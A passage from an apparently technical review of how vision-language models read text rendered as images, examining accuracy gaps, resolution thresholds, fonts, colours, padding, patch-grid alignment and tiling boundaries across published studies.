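Their prompts probably made the effect larger, because they told the models how to mark the final answer but did not ask for working. Even on text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 19.5% of the GSM8K problems. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format. The same model then solved 83.6% of the problems as text and 81.3% as images on GSM-Symbolic, a set derived from GSM8K. The two studies used different problems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that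 asking for working can prevent much of the loss.

It does not do so for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 78.8% to 50.1% on the same problems despite the request. Liu and colleagues also tried a step-by-step prompt, which helped InternVL3.5-8B considerably on two sets of questions but made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B. Models trained to reason at length before answering still show some gap. On VISTA-Bench, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 6.5.

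Some of the accuracy gap between text and images remains even when a model reads the question correctly and is asked to reason. Van Sprang and colleagues checked this by having each model transcribe the images in a separate call. On the MMLU questions it transcribed perfectly, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 90.1% correctly as text and 85.1% as images. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o-mini were 84.4% and 77.0%. The researchers suspect the cause is how models represent text and images internally. Among open models, those with more similar vectors for a word and a picture of that word gave more consistent answers across formats. This correlation covers only a small number of models and doesn't establish the cause.

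Models sometimes score higher with images of text than with the text itself. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text of the paper and 77.3% with images of its pages. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains to training data full of real documents. But the comparison may be unfair. They report in the main text that they removed questions that depend on tables and figures, but state in an appendix note that the same scores come from exactly those questions. If the note is right, the page images contained information that the text version lacked.

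### Resolution and the legibility threshold

Published findings on resolution seem to conflict. *ReadBench* (Clavié and Brand, 2025) found that resolution made a negligible difference. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on science questions barely changed when images were reduced from full to half size, but dropped steeply in most models below half size.

A legibility threshold would explain both findings. Once letters are large enough to read, extra pixels add nothing, but below that size every further reduction loses text. Resolution would then seem not to matter in a study that compares only legible versions, while a study that goes below the threshold would find a steep loss.

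REST+, the part of van Sprang and colleagues' work that varies the rendering, lets us test this on a single set of questions. They rendered 1,085 MMLU questions in three fonts at 50, 100 and 200 DPI. Fifteen models answered each version and, in a separate call, transcribed it. The table shows six of the models.

| | Correct answers (%) at 50 DPI | 100 DPI | 200 DPI | Perfect transcripts (%) at 50 DPI | 100 DPI | 200 DPI |
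|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.4 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 57.4 | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 74.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 73.9 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.1 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.7 | 81.7 | 81.9 | 77.8 | 95.5 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| InternVL3-14B | 80.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 88.6 |

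Between 100 and 200 DPI, accuracy changes by at most 1.4 points for these models. *ReadBench* calls the effect of resolution negligible, as would anyone who tested only those two settings. But from 100 to 50 DPI, accuracy falls by 10.6 points for Haiku and 7.2 for Mistral-Small, the largest losses of all 15 models. Both also transcribe far fewer questions correctly at 50 DPI, while Gemini's transcripts are barely worse and its accuracy doesn't fall.

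Letter size is also consistent with this. Capitals in common 10- to 12-point type are 5 to 6 pixels high at 50 DPI and 10 to 12 pixels high at 100 DPI. Reading deteriorates at about 5 pixels in tests on clean text, and Li, Sleem and colleagues saw recognition level off at around 12 pixels.

The threshold does not account for the whole loss, however. Some models apparently answer worse on small text even when they can copy it out correctly. When resolution falls from 100 to 50 DPI, Haiku loses 10.6 points across all questions and 2.3 on those it transcribed perfectly. For Mistral-Small, the loss shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.7, and for GPT-5-mini it hardly changes, from 4.0 to 3.4.

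Comparing only perfect transcripts leaves a different set of questions at each resolution. At 50 DPI, it discards over 40% of Haiku's questions. Those that remain are probably shorter and perhaps easier, which would hide part of the loss.

The published averages imply that Haiku answered about 62% of the discarded questions correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A wrong letter in a paragraph rarely changes its meaning, and a language model can often work out a blurred word from its neighbours. The text around a serial number or an invoice amount gives no such help, so a resolution good enough for exam questions may be too low for forms and tables of figures. The scrambled-text test in *MonkeyOCRv2* separates reading words from guessing them, since a model cannot use its knowledge of language to guess words that make no sense in their context.

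How a model divides an image also affects where the threshold lies. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens on a question at every DPI, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-32B used 106 at 50 DPI and 978 at 200. InternVL cuts images into fixed-size tiles, so it presumably enlarges small renders to fill them. Enlarging spreads each letter over more patches, though it cannot restore lost detail. The newer InternVL3.5, which has a component that adjusts the resolution of its visual tokens, was the only model in Sun and colleagues' tests whose accuracy held up at every size.

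Above the threshold, larger letters can slightly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues drew questions in Arial at five sizes, from 9 to 64 points, in images 800 pixels wide. The two models they tested did worst at 9 points and best at 32 to 48. At 64 points, accuracy levelled off or declined slightly, which the researchers attribute to the text breaking into more lines. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had a modality gap of 7.7 percentage points with 9-point text and almost none with larger text. Its gap on the benchmark as a whole was 3.1 percentage points.

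Results for whole pages are consistent with a threshold in text size. In *FinDocMRE*, the stronger models gained little from rendering pages above 110 DPI, where the capitals of 10-point text are about 11 pixels high. *DR Pixel* reports 24% to 45% fewer tokens with a loss of 1 to 4 points. If lower resolution accounts for the whole reduction in tokens, each letter became 13% to 26% shorter. Whether the reduction justifies the loss depends on the size of the smallest text that matters.

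The same trade-off applies to developers who render long texts as images to save tokens. On REST+, Qwen2.5-VL-32B needed about 25% fewer tokens for a question rendered at 50 DPI than for the same question as text. Its accuracy across all questions was nearly the same, at 79.7% on the images and 80.0% on the text. Van Sprang and colleagues report that it was 1.8 points more accurate on the images when counting only the questions it transcribed perfectly. None of the other open models both saved tokens and kept their accuracy.

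*Reading ≠ Seeing* found the best results at the original resolution, but it tested whether models could name typographic properties of text, such as the font, rather than read the text. Recognising a typeface requires finer detail in the letter shapes than reading does, so this result doesn't contradict the plateau in reading accuracy.

### Fonts

The studies disagree even more sharply about fonts.

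| | Fonts compared | Questions counted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Noto Sans Math, DejaVu Sans Mono, and Priestacy, a handwriting font | All | Up to 47 points, with handwriting worst |
| Liu and colleagues | Arial, Times New Roman, Cambria, and Brush Script, a handwriting font | All | Small between standard fonts; 4 points lower with handwriting for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU |
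| Van Sprang and colleagues | DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font | Only those transcribed perfectly | Within 2 points for most models |

Sun and colleagues suggest that the conflict with REST+ arises because they counted correct answers, whereas REST+ mainly measures consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer in every format. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because van Sprang and colleagues also report accuracy for each font, and it hardly varies either.

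The choice of fonts explains more. Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that models performed about equally well on ordinary printed fonts but clearly worse on handwriting. REST+ includes a cursive font, but models read it easily. Across all questions, Haiku scored 82.2% with it and 82.7% with DejaVu Sans. REST+ therefore provides little evidence about the elaborate handwriting that models struggled with in the other two studies.

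Counting only perfect transcripts also hides how much a font affects reading, because it excludes the questions that the model misread. On all questions, Haiku scored 76.3% with Courier New, 6.4 points below DejaVu Sans. On the questions it transcribed perfectly, the difference was 1.1 points. Van Sprang and colleagues recognise that Haiku has trouble reading Courier New. They designed their method to separate reading from reasoning, and it shows that the font has little effect on how a model uses text it has read correctly. But a developer choosing a font for a report needs the figure for all questions, because misreading a question is as bad as reasoning badly about it.

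The 47-point figure is also an extreme, since it comes from the combination of model and question set with the largest swing among the many that Sun and colleagues tested. Handwriting can have a much smaller effect. In Liu and colleagues' results, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score by 4 points and raised the modality gap of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking from 3.1 points to 9.2. The evidence suggests that typeface usually matters little for documents in standard fonts, but Haiku's trouble with Courier New shows that a particular model can have a weakness that doesn't appear in the averages.

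### Colours and the best of many renderings

Van Sprang and colleagues also rendered each question in one of six colours at 200 DPI and found that every model scored higher with at least one colour than with black. They conclude that coloured text, especially red and yellow, tends to help. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, answered 86.8% of questions correctly when the text was red and 81.9% when it was black.

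This conclusion is doubtful because each colour covers only about 181 of the 1,085 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its score on 181 random questions will typically be off by about 3 points. With six groups, chance alone puts the best one about 4 points ahead on average. Across the 15 models, the best colour beat black by an average of 4.0 points, as one would expect if colour had no effect.

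Thirteen of the 15 models did better on questions in red than on questions in black, but the difference may come from the questions rather than the colour. The researchers assigned colours to the questions in rotation, so every model received the same questions in red. If those questions happened to be slightly easier, most models would do better on them whatever their colour. To isolate the effect of colour, the researchers would have to draw the same questions in both red and black and compare the answers.

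Choi, Mukesh and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Multimodal Reasoning via Image Prompt Packaging*, drew the user's question in a blank strip above the picture it refers to and sent both as one image to save text tokens. They tested 125 combinations of font, colour and size on three sets of questions about images, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy shifted by 10 to 30 points between renderings.

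Larger type needs a taller strip, which makes the whole image larger. The service may then shrink the image, including the picture underneath the strip. Worse performance with large type could therefore come from the smaller picture rather than from text that is harder to read.

Moving the question into the image also reduced accuracy on some tasks. In the main experiments, which used plain Arial, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.2% on 658 questions about financial charts and tables, while the cost dropped by 24%. It lost only 0.7 points on multiple-choice questions in English, and its accuracy on 1,000 pathology images was almost unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.7 points on the financial questions and became 28% more expensive, because Anthropic charged for every added pixel, whereas under OpenAI's tile rule adding a small strip often costs nothing.

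The gap between the best and the worst of 125 renderings needs careful reading, because it grows with the number of renderings even if none of them is truly better. Suppose that a model always answers 80% of the questions in the same way, and that any change in the drawing tips the other 20% towards right or wrong at random. Its score on n questions then varies between renderings with a standard deviation of

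√(0.20 × 0.25 / n).

For 125 renderings, the expected distance between the highest and lowest score is about 5.2 standard deviations. For six renderings, it is about 2.5.

| Questions per rendering | Expected gap between best and worst of 6 (points) | Best and worst of 125 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 16 |
| 100 | 6 | 12 |
| 500 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 |

No font, colour or size has any advantage in this example, but with 100 questions the best rendering still scores 12 points higher than the worst by chance. A gap of 10 points would therefore not be evidence of a real difference, though a gap of 30 would suggest one. The expected gaps are larger if more than 20% of the questions are borderline.

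Such a spread should still concern developers, because it means that a trivial change in how text is drawn can flip many individual answers. But it does not show which rendering to use. The best of the 125 renderings probably owes part of its lead to luck and will probably do less well on new questions. To find out whether its advantage is real, a developer can pick the best and worst renderings on one set of questions and compare them again on another.

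## Experiments with blank margins, position and the patch grid

Unlike a new font or size, a wider margin can leave the letters themselves unchanged and still change the model's input, because the letters move on the patch grid and have more blank space around them. Several experiments isolate these effects by adding blank space to an image or moving the image around a canvas. Most used open models from 2024 and 2025.

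### Accuracy at twelve resolutions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both padding and real resolution in *Res-Bench*, which makes the effect of padding easier to judge. They took 1,200 questions from 13 existing benchmarks, 200 for each of six abilities, from judging a picture's overall content to maths and text recognition. They discarded questions that GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5 could both answer without the image. Every original image measured more than 1,344 pixels on both sides. They shrank each one to 12 sizes, with the longer side running from 112 to 1,344 pixels, and gave all the versions to eight models. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on five of the 15 types of question.

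| GPT-4o's accuracy (%), by long side of the image in pixels | 112 | 224 | 448 | 896 | 1,344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the scene | 83.0 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Charts and diagrams | 39.5 | 41.2 | 38.7 | 41.2 | 40.3 |
| Text in photos | 24.9 | 48.3 | 56.0 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Questions about documents | 20.9 | 30.9 | 59.7 | 81.8 | 84.4 |
| Extracting key information | 1.6 | 18.7 | 45.7 | 69.1 | 71.0 |

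GPT-4o understood scenes about as well at 112 pixels as at 1,344. On the three text tasks, its accuracy climbed steeply and then levelled off at around 800 to 900 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL followed the same pattern, scoring 0.3% on key information at 112 pixels, 77.4% at 896 and 76.2% at 1,344. This is the same legibility threshold, measured by image size instead of letter height. On a Letter page in 10-point type, capitals would be about 4 pixels high at 448 pixels, 8 at 896 and 12 at 1,344. The test documents vary, so this is only a rough check, but it agrees with the thresholds found on rendered text.

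GPT-4o scored as well on charts 112 pixels wide as on full-size charts, although it can hardly have read the labels at that width. In many cases it was probably guessing or relying on general knowledge. A flat accuracy curve is evidence of robustness only if the accuracy is well above what a model could get by guessing.

Li and colleagues conclude that native-resolution models have higher peak scores, while tiling models hold up better on small images. Qwen2.5-VL, a native-resolution model, went from 36.2% at the smallest size to 59.9% at the largest, while LLaVA-OneVision, which tiles, went from 42.0% to 53.8%. But MiniCPM-o-2.6 also tiles, and its scores of 36.3% and 58.5% are almost the same as Qwen's. The comparison includes only two native-resolution models and three tiling models, so differences in training could explain the pattern as well as differences in design could.

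The researchers also tried to remove the sensitivity by fine-tuning a small Qwen2.5-VL on 628 images of spatial scenes, each at all 12 sizes. Accuracy on the spatial questions rose from 45.4% to 60.7%, but text recognition stayed at 54.0%. The model's total swing in accuracy from one size to the next barely changed, from 22.4 points to 22.0. The training evidently taught the model the task, but there is little evidence that it made the model less sensitive to size.

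### Padding a small image

To test padding, Li and colleagues added blank pixels around the versions with a long side of 224 or 448 pixels. This adds visual tokens but no information. The researchers do not name the model, but its scores without padding match Qwen2.5-VL's exactly, so the last column gives Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on real images of each size.

| Long side of the canvas | 224-pixel image, padded (%) | 448-pixel image, padded (%) | Real image of this size (%) |
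|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 44.5 | 53.2 | |
| 672 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| 784 | 44.7 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| 896 | 43.8 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| 1,008 | 44.3 | 53.8 | 60.7 |
| 1,232 | 43.4 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| 1,344 | 44.0 | 52.5 | 59.9 |

Moderate padding raised the 448-pixel image's score by up to 2.1 points, but on the largest canvas, where eight ninths of the area was blank, the score was 0.7 points below its starting value. Li and colleagues hypothesize that extra visual tokens at first make the model rely more on the image and less on prior knowledge, until the blank tokens begin to dilute its attention.

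The changes are small. Out of 1,200 questions, the gain of 2.1 points is 25 questions and the loss of 0.7 points is eight. If padding flipped 10% of the answers, or 120, with right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips equally likely, the net change would have a standard deviation of √120, or about 11 questions. The gain is a little over twice that, but it is also the best of six results, which makes it weaker evidence. The loss is less than one standard deviation, so chance could easily explain it. Some padding could plausibly give a modest benefit, but the test does not establish that a large margin does harm.

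Replacing the 448-pixel image with a real 896-pixel one added 6.6 points, much more than padding did. Li and colleagues also enlarged the small image to 896 pixels with a super-resolution model, which generates plausible detail, and gained 2.6 points, hardly more than with padding. Schild and de Melo tried super-resolution in preliminary tests but dropped it because it invented textures, especially in fine detail. This is a serious risk on documents, where an invented stroke can turn one digit into another.

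### Padding compared with enlargement

*Can't Find Waldo*, the study by Schild and de Melo, separates several effects that a single padding test mixes together. They drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, covering general pictures, scientific charts and maths diagrams, and gave them to ten open models. They then made larger versions of every image, at scales from 1.5 to 6 times the original, in three ways:

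- They enlarged the image itself by interpolation, which calculates new pixels from their neighbours and adds no detail.
- They placed the unchanged image on a large white canvas, extended in both dimensions.
- They placed it on a long white canvas, extended in one dimension only.

On each kind of canvas, the image sat either in the centre or in the top-left corner. The top-left position keeps the image's original alignment with the patch grid in any model that does not resize its input.

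Plain accuracy can hide instability, since answers that turn wrong may cancel out others that turn right. Schild and de Melo therefore use two measures. The area under the scaling curve (AUSC) covers only questions that a model got right on the original image. If A₁ to A_M are the shares of these that it still gets right at each of M scales, then

AUSC = (1 / (M − 1)) × [½(A₁ + A₂) + ½(A₂ + A₃) + … + ½(A_{M−1} + A_M)].

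The AUSC averages the share of right answers that a model keeps at each scale, with the first and last scales given half weight. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its right answers at three scales has an AUSC of 80%, and a higher score is better. The prediction variance score (PVS) is the share of the model's original wrong answers that a transformation turns into right ones. A high PVS means that many errors depend on how the image was presented.

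| Model | Right on original (%) | AUSC (%): long canvas, centre | Long canvas, top left | Large canvas, centre | Large canvas, top left | Enlarged image | Average PVS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 44.8 | 75.2 | 71.6 | 84.5 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.2 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 84.6 | 35.1 |
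| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.6 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 83.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.0 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 77.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 68.3 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.9 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 77.7 | 47.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.2 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 59.3 | 75.1 | 32.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.9 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 89.0 | 42.7 |

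The absolute level of AUSC means little because some of the original right answers were lucky, and a model would lose some of those after any change, even a harmless one. Schild and de Melo advise using the measures only to compare models on the same questions. Comparisons between columns are also informative, because every column uses the same questions and starting answers.

Enlargement hurts some models more, and padding hurts others more. Pixtral kept 89.0% of its right answers when the image was enlarged but only about half of them on a long canvas. Qwen3-VL-8B lost little from padding but kept only 68.3% of its right answers on enlarged images. Within the Qwen3-VL family, larger models lost more from enlargement, which is surprising because they did better on the original images. Schild and de Melo suspect that Qwen3-VL-8B is overfitted to a narrow range of detail per token. Enlarging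 an image as a precaution can therefore make a capable model less reliable.

Many of the Qwen models kept fewer right answers on charts and maths diagrams than on general pictures. Schild and de Melo think this is because the answer to a chart question often depends on one small region, although the benchmarks do not record the size of that region.

### Why a long canvas does more harm

A long canvas, extended to four times its original width, has four times the area, while a large canvas, extended by the same factor in both dimensions, has 16 times the area. The long canvas did more damage in nearly every comparison, which suggests that blank tokens are not the main problem, since the large canvas has more of them. Plain accuracy fell by 5% to 18% on long canvases and by at most 10% on large ones. For centred images, the difference in AUSC was 18.6 points for Pixtral and 15.0 for Llama-3.2.

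Shrinking cannot explain this either. A limit on the long side shrinks both canvases by the same factor, and a token limit shrinks the large one more, so the model receives the picture at least as big on the long canvas as on the large one.

Schild and de Melo blame the way models keep track of position. The encoder's layers receive the patches as a list, so the model attaches a code to each patch for its place in the image. Most training images have ordinary proportions, so a very long canvas produces combinations of positions that were rare in training. Results from the Qwen family fit this explanation. On centred images, the gap between the two canvases was 9.3 points for Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and Schild and de Melo think training on more varied shapes could explain the improvement.

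The argument works by elimination, since the experiments did not alter the position codes themselves. In Llama-3.2, which splits images into tiles, a long canvas also changes the arrangement of the tiles. LLaVA-1.5 is an exception, because its score fell less for centred images on the long canvas than on the large one. Cropping the long image to its central square would have this effect, because it would remove the padding. It would also remove content in the corner, where LLaVA-1.5 lost 13 points more.

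The finding suggests that very wide crops of documents may also cause errors. A strip cut from the foot of a page can keep small print at full size, but several of these models did worse on images many times as wide as they were high. Newer models may do better, as Qwen2.5-VL did.

### Blank space compared with clutter

Padded images might confuse models simply because large white borders are unusual in photos. To check this, Schild and de Melo took high-resolution photos from V\*Bench and painted everything white except the region the question was about. All the models did better on the painted versions than on the originals, so the researchers conclude that white areas are not harmful in themselves.

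The control supports only the narrower claim that blank tokens interfere with a model less than cluttered ones do. Painting over the rest of a photo keeps the image size and the number of tokens the same, but it also removes every distracting object and shows the model where to look. Showing that blank tokens are harmless would require comparing the painted photo with a crop of the same region at the same scale, with no white around it.

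Schild and de Melo also examined attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of an image. They chose cases in which padding had turned a right answer wrong. In Qwen2-VL-2B, some of the weight had moved from the picture to the blank area. These examples illustrate attention dilution, but without maps for cases in which the answer stayed right, it is unclear whether the shift in attention caused the errors.

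### How many errors padding can rescue

PVS is defined for one scale at a time, but the published values seem to count something else. Taken at face value, they would mean that a third to a half of all errors disappear when the image changes. Llama-3.2 has an average PVS of 47.7%, but Schild and de Melo also report in an appendix that its answers changed from wrong to right on an average of 8.3% of all questions, which is about 17% of those it had got wrong. The table most likely counts a question as rescued if the model got it right at any of the scales.

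A model given several attempts at a question may also get it right by luck. Llama-3.2 originally got about half of the questions wrong, and it answered 77% of these correctly in at least one altered version. A model that picked at random among four options would get a question right at least once in five independent tries 76% of the time. The models' answers are not independent guesses, and not every question has four options, but the comparison shows that one correct answer in several attempts proves little.

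Schild and de Melo conclude that only a small fraction of errors stem from fundamental limits in reasoning. The data do not support that, because many of the corrected answers may have been borderline or lucky. They do support the more modest claim that if a model's answer changes when white space is added around the image, the original answer was not secure, whether it was right or wrong.

### Where the content sits

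In the table above, models scored higher with the image in the centre than in the top-left corner in 19 of 20 comparisons. On the large canvas, the advantage was between 0.4 and 2.0 points for every model except LLaVA-1.5, and one point is only about five questions. Still, if shifts on the patch grid were the main source of error, the top-left corner should have given higher scores, because it preserves the alignment. Schild and de Melo infer that models have learned to expect content in the centre.

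Two earlier studies found the opposite. In *HRScene*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed a photo in one cell of an otherwise white grid and asked models a question about it. They used 500 questions and moved each photo through every position in grids of up to 10 by 10 cells. A second test filled the other cells with similar photos and asked for the row and column of the one that matched a caption. Models did worst when the target was in the middle region, a pattern the researchers call "lost-in-the-middle".

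Accuracy seems to depend on the photo's place in the two-dimensional image rather than its place in the token sequence. The supplement to *HRScene* plots accuracy against the number of patches that come before the photo and shows no clear pattern. Token order could have been the cause, since language models have a similar weakness with facts in the middle of a long text.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *V²R-Bench*, moved single objects and arrows around an image and asked what the object was or which way the arrow pointed. All seven models they compared did better near the edges than in the middle. Models recognized only 2% to 7% of objects at any position, so the differences for objects mean little, but the arrow results are clearer. Three of the models also appear in *Can't Find Waldo*.

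| Model | Right answers kept on large canvas (%): centre | Top left | Arrows read correctly (%): middle | Near the edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.3 | 59.3 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.0 | 83.0 | 39.4 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 71.9 | 70.4 | 27.2 | 35.9 |

The same models gave opposite results, so the choice of models cannot explain the conflict. The tests differ, however. Schild and de Melo moved a whole picture, while Fan and colleagues moved a single object. Even at its smallest scale, the picture fills two thirds of the canvas's width, so it covers both the middle and some of the outer area. Schild and de Melo also used only one corner, whereas Fan and colleagues compared the middle with everything around it. Models could do worse in the top-left corner than in the centre and still do better, on average, around the edges.

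Position therefore matters, but these results give no general rule about the best place for content. They concern pictures, objects and arrows, so inferring from them where on a page a model reads small print best would be risky.

### Letters cut by the patch grid

If the border between two patches cuts a "d" just before its upright stroke, the left patch contains something like a "c" and the right one a vertical line. The encoder's layers have to combine the two patches' vectors before the model can represent the letter as a "d". Shifting the page by a few pixels makes the border cut other letters instead.

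With large, sparse text, the model has capacity to spare for these repairs. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* examines what happens as the text becomes denser. The researchers filled images with more and more text and had DeepSeek-OCR, a model designed to read text from few visual tokens, transcribe them. They shuffled blocks of the source texts to make guessing from context harder. They measured errors by edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, scaled from 0 (a perfect copy) to 1.

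Accuracy fell in three stages as the amount of text in the image increased. Transcripts of short texts were nearly perfect. At intermediate lengths, results were unstable, and two images with the same amount of text could give a good transcript and a garbled one. Accuracy collapsed on very long texts, with an edit distance above 0.6. The longest text in the unstable range was about 2.2 times as long as the shortest, so if errors began at 5,000 characters, the collapse would come at around 11,000. InternVL3.5-8B and a Qwen2.5-VL model showed the same three stages.

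To find out whether the patch grid caused the unstable results, the researchers took badly transcribed images from the unstable and collapsed ranges. They shrank each image by 16 pixels, the width of a patch, so that it could move within the model's fixed input. Then they shifted it across the width and height of one patch in steps of 2 pixels, had the model transcribe every version and kept the best transcript. The best edit distance was below 0.05 for nearly all the images from the unstable range, but the model still transcribed those from the collapsed range badly at every position.

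The contrast shows that the unstable errors are reversible. The information was still in the image, and the model could extract it from some versions but not others. In the collapsed range, moving the text did not help, apparently because there was too much of it for the available tokens.

The experiment is less conclusive about the cause. Shrinking the image by 16 pixels recalculates the pixels in every letter, so a failed transcript may come out right because the pixels changed rather than because the letters moved. It would also help to know whether other trivial changes, such as a slight change in brightness, correct as many transcripts when a model gets the same number of attempts.

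This result also doesn't give developers a usable method, because the researchers picked the best transcript by comparing each one with the correct text, which a developer who needs a transcript does not have. The best result is also a poor guide to a typical one. There are nine offsets in each direction, or 81 combinations. If every version had an independent 10% chance of a good transcript, the best of nine would be good 61% of the time and the best of 81 almost always, even though any single version would fail 90% of the time.

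A developer could transcribe several shifted copies of an image and treat any characters that differ between the transcriptions as doubtful. This method would need its own test, since a model may make the same mistake on most copies. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* lists remedies among its open questions.

### Averaging over several grids

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) proposes a remedy that combines the results from several grid positions instead of choosing among them. A vision model processes an image four times, with the grid shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically, in both directions or not at all. The method then realigns the four outputs and averages them, with no further training.

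Ercan tested the method with DINOv2 and DINOv3, two vision encoders from Meta, on tasks other than reading. In segmentation, which labels every pixel with a category such as road or car, the standard score for overlap with the correct regions rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The error in estimating distances from a photo fell from 0.651 to 0.628. In matching points between two pictures of the same scene, accuracy rose by 1.0 point with DINOv3 and 3.8 with DINOv2.

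Part of the gain comes from processing the image several times, regardless of how it is shifted. On one set of street scenes, a single pass scored 52.9, four passes with ordinary shifts scored 53.2, and four with the half-patch offsets scored 53.5. Four passes took 88 milliseconds per image, compared with 21 for a single pass. Using sixteen offsets instead of four took four times as long and added less than 0.1 points.

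The method does not carry over directly to reading. A segmentation model produces one result for each pixel, so its four outputs can be aligned and averaged, but a VLM produces sentences, which cannot be averaged. A developer would have to combine the models' probabilities for each next token or take a majority vote among the finished answers. Averaging the patch vectors at the start would let the compute-intensive layers run only once, but when Ercan tried this on segmentation, the score fell from 51.9 to 44.5.

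## One-pixel resizes: text that is read correctly but not used

In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked the open model MiniCPM-V-4.5 the same question about two versions of a photo that differed by one pixel in height. The model cut one version into four tiles and correctly answered "24". It cut the other into two tiles and answered "1", even though the "24" was still legible in that version. When the researchers reused the visual tokens behind the wrong answer and told the model where to look, it read out the "24" below the name "LOPEZ".

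*MiniCPM-V* (2024), which describes earlier models in the family, gives a tiling rule under which one pixel can have this effect. The model divides the image's area by that of its encoder's standard input, 448 by 448 pixels, and rounds up to get N. It then splits the image into N − 1, N or N + 1 tiles, using whichever grid makes the tiles closest to square.

An A4 page rendered at 72 DPI measures 595 by 842 pixels, about 2.5 times the encoder's area, so N is 3 and the model can use two, three or four tiles. Two tiles, one above the other, are each 1.413 times as wide as they are high. Four tiles in a two-by-two grid are each 1.415 times as high as they are wide, so the model uses two tiles, which are slightly closer to square. If the page is one pixel shorter, the two ratios swap and the model uses four. The model also resizes each tile to the encoder's area, so capitals in 10-point text,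 7 pixels high in this render, end up about 6 pixels high with two tiles and 9 with four. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) also describes partitioning images before encoding, though its thresholds may differ.

A visual configuration boundary is an image size at which a model switches to another visual configuration. Lin and colleagues tested whether answers change more often at these boundaries than at other sizes, and examined what goes wrong when they change.

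### Pairs of images one pixel apart

A single changed answer is weak evidence that the boundary matters, because padding or a slight shift can also change a borderline answer. To isolate the boundary's effect, Lin and colleagues made two pairs of images from each source image and asked the same question about all four. The images in each pair differ by one pixel in height or width. Those in the crossing pair fall on opposite sides of a boundary, while those in the control pair, which are close to them in size, share the same configuration.

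The correctness-flip rate (CFR) is the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for N pairs

CFR = (1 / N) × Σ |s₁ − s₂|.

The excess is the CFR of the crossing pairs minus that of the control pairs. If 12 of 100 answers flip in crossing pairs and 6 of 100 flip in control pairs, the excess is 6 percentage points. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the flips.

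The table gives the excess for seven models on four benchmarks. A dagger marks values whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Excess flips (percentage points) | VQAv2 (photos) | TextVQA (text in photos) | DocVQA (documents) | ChartQA (charts) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.37† | 4.69 | 6.25 | 2.73 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.47 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 7.42 | 5.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.52† | 7.03 | 7.03 | 3.52† | 5.27 |
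| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 3.12 | 4.30 | 7.81 | 4.30 | 4.88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.91 | 6.84 | 6.25 | 5.08 | 5.52 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5.26† | 10.87† | 16.67† | 9.09† | 10.47 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.21 | 8.70 | 3.33† | 0.00† | 4.06 |
| Mean | 3.84 | 6.62 | 7.32 | 4.59 | 5.59 |

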